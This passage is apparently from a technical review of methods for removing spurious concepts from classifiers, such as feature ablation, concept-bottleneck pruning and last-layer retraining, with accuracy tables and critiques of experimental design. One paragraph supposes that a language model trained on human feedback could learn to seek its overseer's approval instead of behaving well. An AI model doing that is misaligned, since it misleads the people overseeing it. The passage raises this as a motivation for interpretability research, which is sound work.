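| CBP | Fitted on core keywords only | 83.3% / 67.7% | 90.1% / 86.8% | 94.7% / 91.5% |
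| Oracle | Trained on balanced data | 93.0% / 91.4% | 95.1% / 91.7% | 95.7% / 90.5% |

CircuitLasso's main advantage is speed. It took 37 seconds on Pythia-70M and 107 seconds on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 258 and 908 seconds for SHIFT. These times exclude the time people spend interpreting 41 to 71 features, which is probably longer than the computation. CircuitLasso also classified profession slightly more accurately than SHIFT in every comparison. But it starts from a different classifier, and the results don't include that classifier's accuracy before the gender features were removed, so some of the difference may have existed before the edit.

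Retraining mattered more for the larger models. Without it, SHIFT closed 86% of the gap in profession accuracy on Pythia-70M, but only 13% on Gemma-2-2B and 25% on Gemma-2-9B. CircuitLasso closed 92%, 31% and 43%, respectively. With retraining, both methods closed at least 96% of the gap on all three models.

The ablation must have left the old classifier with unsuitable weights or a displaced threshold, which would explain the poor results without retraining. On Gemma-2-2B, gender accuracy after SHIFT was 51.6%, close to the ideal 50%, so little reliance on gender remained. A new linear classifier reached 94.2% accuracy on profession using the same edited activations, which shows that they still contained the evidence needed to predict it.

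In this design, removing the gender features can easily shift the classifier's threshold, because those features are active throughout the training set. If they add 1 to the output for "nurse" on average, removing them lowers that output by the same amount, which favours "professor". No published result includes a correction that adds this average back to the intercept, so it's unclear how much of the benefit of retraining comes from new weights and how much from a better threshold.

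CBP also does well on the larger models. On Gemma-2-9B, it used 20 keywords and no autoencoder, and matched the worst-group accuracy of the best retrained edit. When an editor can list the core concepts, building a classifier from them may be simpler than finding the spurious ones.

### What one easy concept can show

Gender is an unusually easy concept to find in a biography, because pronouns and first names reveal it. Many of the 67 features in the original SHIFT experiment detected those words. An obvious alternative to ablating features is to delete the words before training. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that this narrowed the gender gap across 28 occupations but didn't close it. The SHIFT experiments don't include this comparison, so they can't show how much feature ablation improves on deleting the words.

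SHIFT's procedure doesn't require anyone to know the spurious concept in advance, as the researchers also point out, but the people who judged the features had set up the biography task themselves and knew that gender was the problem. The volunteers who pruned PCBMs for Yuksekgonul and colleagues had a more realistic job, since nobody had told them which spurious concept had been built into the training data.

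*Sparse Feature Circuits* proposes SHIFT partly because a language model trained on human feedback might learn to seek approval instead of behaving well, if the two always coincide in training. A feature for "what the overseer will approve of" would be far harder to recognise than a feature for "she", and the biography results are little evidence of whether a person could do it. The automated test uses product reviews to add a second spurious concept, but positive and negative opinions are also easy to name, and no person judges the features in that test.

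### Features that change with the random seed

SHIFT also depends on which autoencoder is used. Two autoencoders trained on the same activations but initialized with different random seeds learn partly different features, so the removal list of 55 features is specific to one autoencoder.

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested how much this affects ablation in the image encoders DINOv2 and SigLIP. For each of three combinations of encoder, layer and autoencoder size, Li trained five autoencoders from different seeds and paired each feature in one with a feature in another so that the paired directions agreed as closely as possible overall. Li then ablated the two features in each pair separately and compared the resulting changes in the encoder's output. An ablation "carried" if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of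 the first change.

Ablations carried over for 12%, 41% and 70% of the pairs in the three settings. They almost never carried over in control comparisons, such as those with autoencoders whose directions stayed random, so the matches are real. But only 8%, 33% and 58% of the features had a match that worked in each of the other four autoencoders.

At one layer of DINOv2, ablations carried over for 41% of pairs with 6,144 features and for 70% with half as many. When the single match was poor, combining several features from the second autoencoder hardly helped, so the missing features had not simply split into parts that Li could recombine.

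These results concern single features in image encoders, whereas SHIFT removes dozens of features from a language model at once. The combined effect of removing them may be more stable than the individual features. Li cites earlier work that found that subspaces (sets of directions taken together) recurred across seeds when single features did not. If gender occupies such a subspace, two people using different autoencoders could remove different features and still get similar classifiers.

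Testing this would require several autoencoders for the same language model, a new human judgement of each autoencoder's features, and a measurement of worst-group accuracy after each edit. The published biography results give one figure per method and model, without the spread across seeds or judges, so small differences, such as worst-group accuracy of 76.0% for SHIFT and 75.8% for CircuitLasso, can't show which method is better.

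## How the edits compare with fine-tuning on target data

Yuksekgonul and colleagues report that, across ten MetaShift shifts, a simple edit recovers "almost half" of the accuracy that fine-tuning gains. On average, pruning and renormalising a PCBM raised accuracy on the shifted class by 9.3 points, while fine-tuning raised it by 20.2, so the edit recovered 46% of fine-tuning's gain. Pruning alone recovered 14% when calculated from the published averages, or about 10% when calculated from the ten separate results. For the PCBM-h, which adds a residual predictor, pruning and renormalising recovered 31%.

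The average does not reliably indicate the result for any one shift. The table gives gains in percentage points for the PCBM, followed by the share of the gap closed for both models.

| Shifted class and its companion | PCBM, gain from edit | PCBM, gain from fine-tuning | PCBM, share closed | PCBM-h, share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed: dog → cat | 0 | 16 | 0% | 14% |
| Bed: cat → dog | 4 | 26 | 15% | 0% |
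| Table: dog → cat | 10 | 24 | 42% | 22% |
| Table: cat → dog | 8 | 10 | 80% | 36% |
| Table: books → dog | 18 | 12 | 150% | 500% |
| Table: books → cat | 18 | 20 | 90% | 300% |
| Car: dog → cat | 3 | 23 | 11% | 0% |
| Car: cat → dog | 22 | 22 | 100% | 125% |
| Cow: dog → cat | 0 | 17 | 0% | 0% |
| Keyboard: dog → cat | 10 | 32 | 31% | 30% |

The 500% comes from a tiny denominator. Fine-tuning that PCBM-h corrected a net one picture in 50, and the edit corrected five.

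Tables account for much of the PCBM's average. The edit closed 82% of the gap over the four table shifts, but only 28% over the other six. This is partly because the edit gained more on tables (13.5 points against 6.4) and partly because fine-tuning gained less on them (16.5 points against 22.6). The fine-tuned models recognised only 72–82% of the tables, compared with 84–95% of the other objects.

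Small test sets add noise to both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio. With 50 pictures, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about 6 points. Comparing two models on the same pictures can be more precise, depending on how many answers change. If an edit corrects five answers and spoils none, its 10-point gain has a standard error of about 4 points. If it corrects twelve and spoils seven, the gain is the same but the standard error is nearly 9 points. Treating the ten shifts as a random sample gives the 46% average a standard error of about 13 points, so the true average could easily be 33% or 60%.

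### Why the oracle is not a ceiling

In the user study, fine-tuning lowered the PCBM's accuracy in two scenarios, from 58% to 52% on paintings that had appeared with lamps and from 74% to 72% on pillows that had appeared with clocks. The volunteers' edits raised accuracy in both, so their share of the gap is negative. Their edits also did better than fine-tuning on cars that had appeared in snow, reaching 78% accuracy compared with 72%.

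Fine-tuning can fall short because it must estimate many weights from a limited number of target pictures. It can also improve one class while making others worse. In the scenario where beds had appeared with cats, fine-tuning raised accuracy on beds from 70% to 82%, but accuracy over all five classes fell from 80% to 67%. Average accuracy on the other four classes must therefore have dropped from about 83% to 63%. Averaged over the nine scenarios, fine-tuning slightly lowered overall accuracy, so on that measure it produced no gain for the edits to match.

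Greedy pruning, a different sort of oracle, chooses each edit by its effect on target accuracy, but it can only delete concepts. To choose four of the ten concepts on the list, it compares 34 candidate edits on a small test set. This favours edits that happen to work well on those pictures, so its accuracy is probably somewhat inflated. Even so, the volunteers beat it in three of the nine scenarios, by about 1, 1 and 4 points.

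The biography experiments use a third kind of oracle, a classifier trained on balanced data, whose labels show which of the two concepts matters. Closing 90% of the gap to this classifier is not the same result as closing 90% of the gap to greedy pruning, so shares of the gap closed aren't comparable across different oracles.

### Retraining the last layer on balanced data

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested how much balanced labels add when the rest of the network stays fixed. They trained networks in the ordinary way, then replaced the last layer with one fitted to a small set with equal numbers of examples from every group. They used logistic regression with a penalty that pushes weights to zero, and averaged the results from ten random balanced subsets.

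Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. Average accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the training data, fell by about 4 points on both. On Waterbirds the method slightly outperformed Group-DRO (91.4%) and needed far fewer group labels.

The networks evidently learned useful features of the birds but weighted them badly. In one test, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds with no counterexamples. It scored 38% on the worst group, but 94% when they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey. This is encouraging for editing a classifier trained on table(dog), since the embedding may describe tables well even if no training picture showed a table without a dog.

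However, changing the last layer can't make up for features the network never learned to extract. Kirichenko and colleagues also made pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. When the digit matched the vehicle in every training picture, they could no longer recover the vehicle accurately from the embedding.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, later applied last-layer retraining to images of skin lesions. Nearly half the benign training images showed a coloured patch stuck to the skin, but none of the malignant ones did. They pasted patches onto malignant images to build balanced validation and test sets.

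| Group | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues report that worst-group performance rose from 64% to 86%, but they track the group that was worst before retraining. The usual definition takes whichever group is worst at each point. After retraining, that group is benign lesions without patches, so the rise is from 64% to 78%.

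For lesions without patches, most of the change looks like a shift in the decision threshold. By the bell-curve estimate used earlier for Waterbirds, the average benign and malignant lesions were 1.95 standard deviations apart before retraining and 1.84 after, so the model separated them no better than before but classified more lesions as malignant. The patches now seem to help in both classes, perhaps because the new layer learned to distinguish pasted patches from real ones. Le and colleagues also found units that responded to the patch when one was present and to the lesion otherwise. The retrained layer kept some of these units, and a single weight cannot separate the two responses.

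Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tested whether the gains from last-layer retraining come from the retraining itself or from the balance of its data. They varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the majority groups, separately in the original training data and the retraining data, while holding the amount of data constant. Retraining gave significant gains only when its data were better balanced than the original training data, and no improvement when the two were equally unbalanced.

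This also explains how some methods work without group labels. Automatic feature reweighting, for example, retrains the last layer on held-out source data and weights each example in proportion to exp(−γp), where p is the probability that the original model assigned to the correct class. With γ = 4, a waterbird over land with p = 0.20 counts about 20 times as much as a waterbird over water with p = 0.95. Hill and colleagues point out that this weighting implicitly balances the groups. Like CBDebug, the method depends on counterexamples in the source data.

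### Adapting with a few target pictures, or unlabelled ones

Unlabelled pictures from the new setting are often easy to collect. Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts*, use them to adapt a concept bottleneck in three steps. The first adjusts the concept vectors so that each class's scores resemble those in the source data. It needs the averages and covariances of the source scores, but not the source pictures. The second refits the concept weights, and the third adds new concepts with weights of their own.

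These steps need labels, so Choi and colleagues make provisional ones. They compare CLIP's zero-shot classifier, which matches pictures to class names, with a linear classifier trained on source embeddings, and take the answer from whichever is more confident. (For medical images they use a version of CLIP trained on medical data.)

The reported gains of up to 28% are in percentage points. The largest was for a PCBM on Waterbirds, where accuracy rose from 32.0% to 60.7%. The next table shows average accuracy on the target data for the two classifiers that supply the labels and for three kinds of concept bottleneck, before and after adaptation. Camelyon17 contains microscope images of tissue from different hospitals.

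| Dataset | Zero-shot | Linear on embeddings | PCBM | Concepts learned without names | Concepts from GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 61.1% | 54.1% | 32.0 → 60.7% | 45.0 → 61.1% | 46.2 → 62.7% |
| MetaShift | 94.7% | 80.4% | 84.5 → 93.7% | 90.5 → 93.8% | 83.7 → 93.9% |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 66.7% | 84.1% | 82.6 → 84.4% | 89.8 → 85.1% | 81.2 → 84.6% |
| Camelyon17 | 84.6% | 93.7% | 89.7 → 91.2% | 95.0 → 92.5% | 91.8 → 93.2% |

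In every row, the adapted models end up close to the accuracy of the better of the two classifiers that label the pictures. Models that started below that accuracy improved, and the two that started above it got worse. The 28-point gain therefore mainly shows that a PCBM can learn to imitate CLIP's zero-shot answers. This is useful to someone who wants those answers in terms of named concepts, but someone who only wants accuracy could use the zero-shot classifier directly.

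One result relevant to pruning is that, for Waterbirds and MetaShift, refitting the concept weights alone worked about as well as all three steps together, and sometimes better. The concept weights seem to be the right thing to change when the shift is in which concepts appear with a class.

A few labelled target images can also guide an edit without training. *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2025) stores the average and spread of every concept score for each class in the source data. The method then runs as few as four new images per class through the model and looks for concepts whose scores vary much more than in the source data. If a concept is unstable for more than half the classes, the method sets its score to zero. If the concept is unstable for fewer classes and was usually active in the class concerned,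 the method doubles its score.

Editing one model with four pictures per class raised its accuracy on a new set of skin images from 65.7% to 70.3%. Fine-tuning with eight per class reached 69.7%. On the original skin images, accuracy fell from 75.3% to 74.5% after editing and to 61.4% after fine-tuning.

The edits worked less well on blood cells. In one model, the edit raised accuracy on a new dataset from 37% to 55%, but fine-tuning on the same pictures raised it to 76%. In another, the edit added 1 point and fine-tuning added 12. The edits again barely reduced accuracy on the original data, while fine-tuning cut the first model's from 99.8% to 63.0%. The main problem in these datasets is that stains and cameras change how a concept looks, so the results are better evidence about unreliable concept scores than about spurious concepts.

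### Ablating a concept during fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning, a 2025 method for language models, makes the edit during training, so it requires training but no target data. A person inspects directions in the model's activations, found by principal component analysis or sparse autoencoders, and marks those that represent unwanted concepts. The model then trains on the unaltered data while those directions are projected out of its activations, so it has to fit the data without them.

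The tests included multiple-choice tasks in which a spurious pattern, such as a link between gender and profession, held in every training example. On test sets with the pattern reversed, the method raised accuracy in some cases from near 0% to near 100%. It failed where the intended and unintended concepts were hard to tell apart, as with questions about subject–verb agreement and questions about pronouns. It can also fail if the marked directions don't capture the whole concept, or if the model learns an unmarked shortcut.

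### Choosing the strength of an edit

Most methods have settings to tune, and Kirichenko and colleagues observe that virtually all work on spurious correlations tunes them with group-labelled data, which is much like using target data. Full pruning with the standard renormalising formula avoids this problem because it has no settings to tune.

But full pruning is not always best. The earlier classifier with two uncorrelated scores has a core weight of 1 and a dog weight of 2. An editor could keep a quarter of the dog weight, 0.5. If the dog score averages a on target tables and −a elsewhere, accuracy with a dog weight of β is Φ((1 + βa)/√(1 + β²)).

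| Dog score on target tables (a) | Unedited (β = 2) | A quarter kept (β = 0.5) | Pruned (β = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, as in the source | 99% | 96% | 84% |
| 1 | 91% | 91% | 84% |
| 0 | 67% | 81% | 84% |
| −1 | 33% | 67% | 84% |

Keeping a quarter loses 3 points if dogs turn out to be irrelevant and gains 7 if the association keeps half its strength. It is a sensible hedge if the editor thinks a reversal is unlikely; otherwise, full pruning is safer.

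Source data can't show whether the edit helps the shifted class, but they can show much of the harm. In the MetaShift tasks, only one class has a different companion in the target data, so source pictures of the other four classes are as good as target pictures for checking whether renormalising makes the model mistake beds for tables. An editor with held-out source data could increase the strength until accuracy on those classes begins to fall. The shifted class needs a different test, because its source accuracy should fall somewhat when the model stops using a clue that works in the source data. If it falls to nearly zero, the threshold has probably moved.

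An editor can estimate the benefit of an edit by artificially breaking the correlation between objects and backgrounds. Kirichenko and colleagues tested a classifier trained on ordinary pictures using ImageNet objects cut out and placed on other backgrounds. It scored 86% with random backgrounds and 92% with black ones. Such comparisons show how much a background misleads the model, and an editor could run them before and after an edit using only source pictures. The patches pasted onto skin lesions suggest, however, that a model may respond to the pasting itself.

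### Controls for a fair comparison

The ten-shift experiment doesn't include renormalising without pruning, a control that would be easy to run. In the earlier invented example, renormalising multiplied the table class's three kept weights by 1.667. If an editor multiplied all four weights by that factor and deleted none, the score for a table with a dog score of 0 would still go from 0.84 to 1.40, as it did after pruning and renormalising. On such pictures, the whole gain comes from the larger weights, which make the classifier more likely to answer "table".

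The two edits give different results on pictures that contain dogs. The bed with a dog on it gets a table output of 3.17 if the editor only scales the weights, and 1.17 if the editor also prunes. This difference won't show up on a test set that has no beds with dogs on them.

Pruning random concepts is a second control. The user study included it, but the tests on the ten shifts with a known companion did not. A random control should remove the same number of concepts and the same total weight as the real edit, because the renormalising factor depends on that total. It should also renormalise if the real edit does. Every comparison should report accuracy on the other classes for both the edited and fine-tuned models.

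The comparison would be more informative if, instead of using one fine-tuned model, researchers reported accuracy after fine-tuning on 1, 2, 4, 8 and more target pictures per class and found the point at which fine-tuning overtakes the edit. This would show how many labelled pictures are needed to beat the edit, which would help someone decide whether to collect them. In the skin-image comparison, which provides a single data point of this kind, an edit based on four pictures per class did about as well on the new images as fine-tuning on eight.
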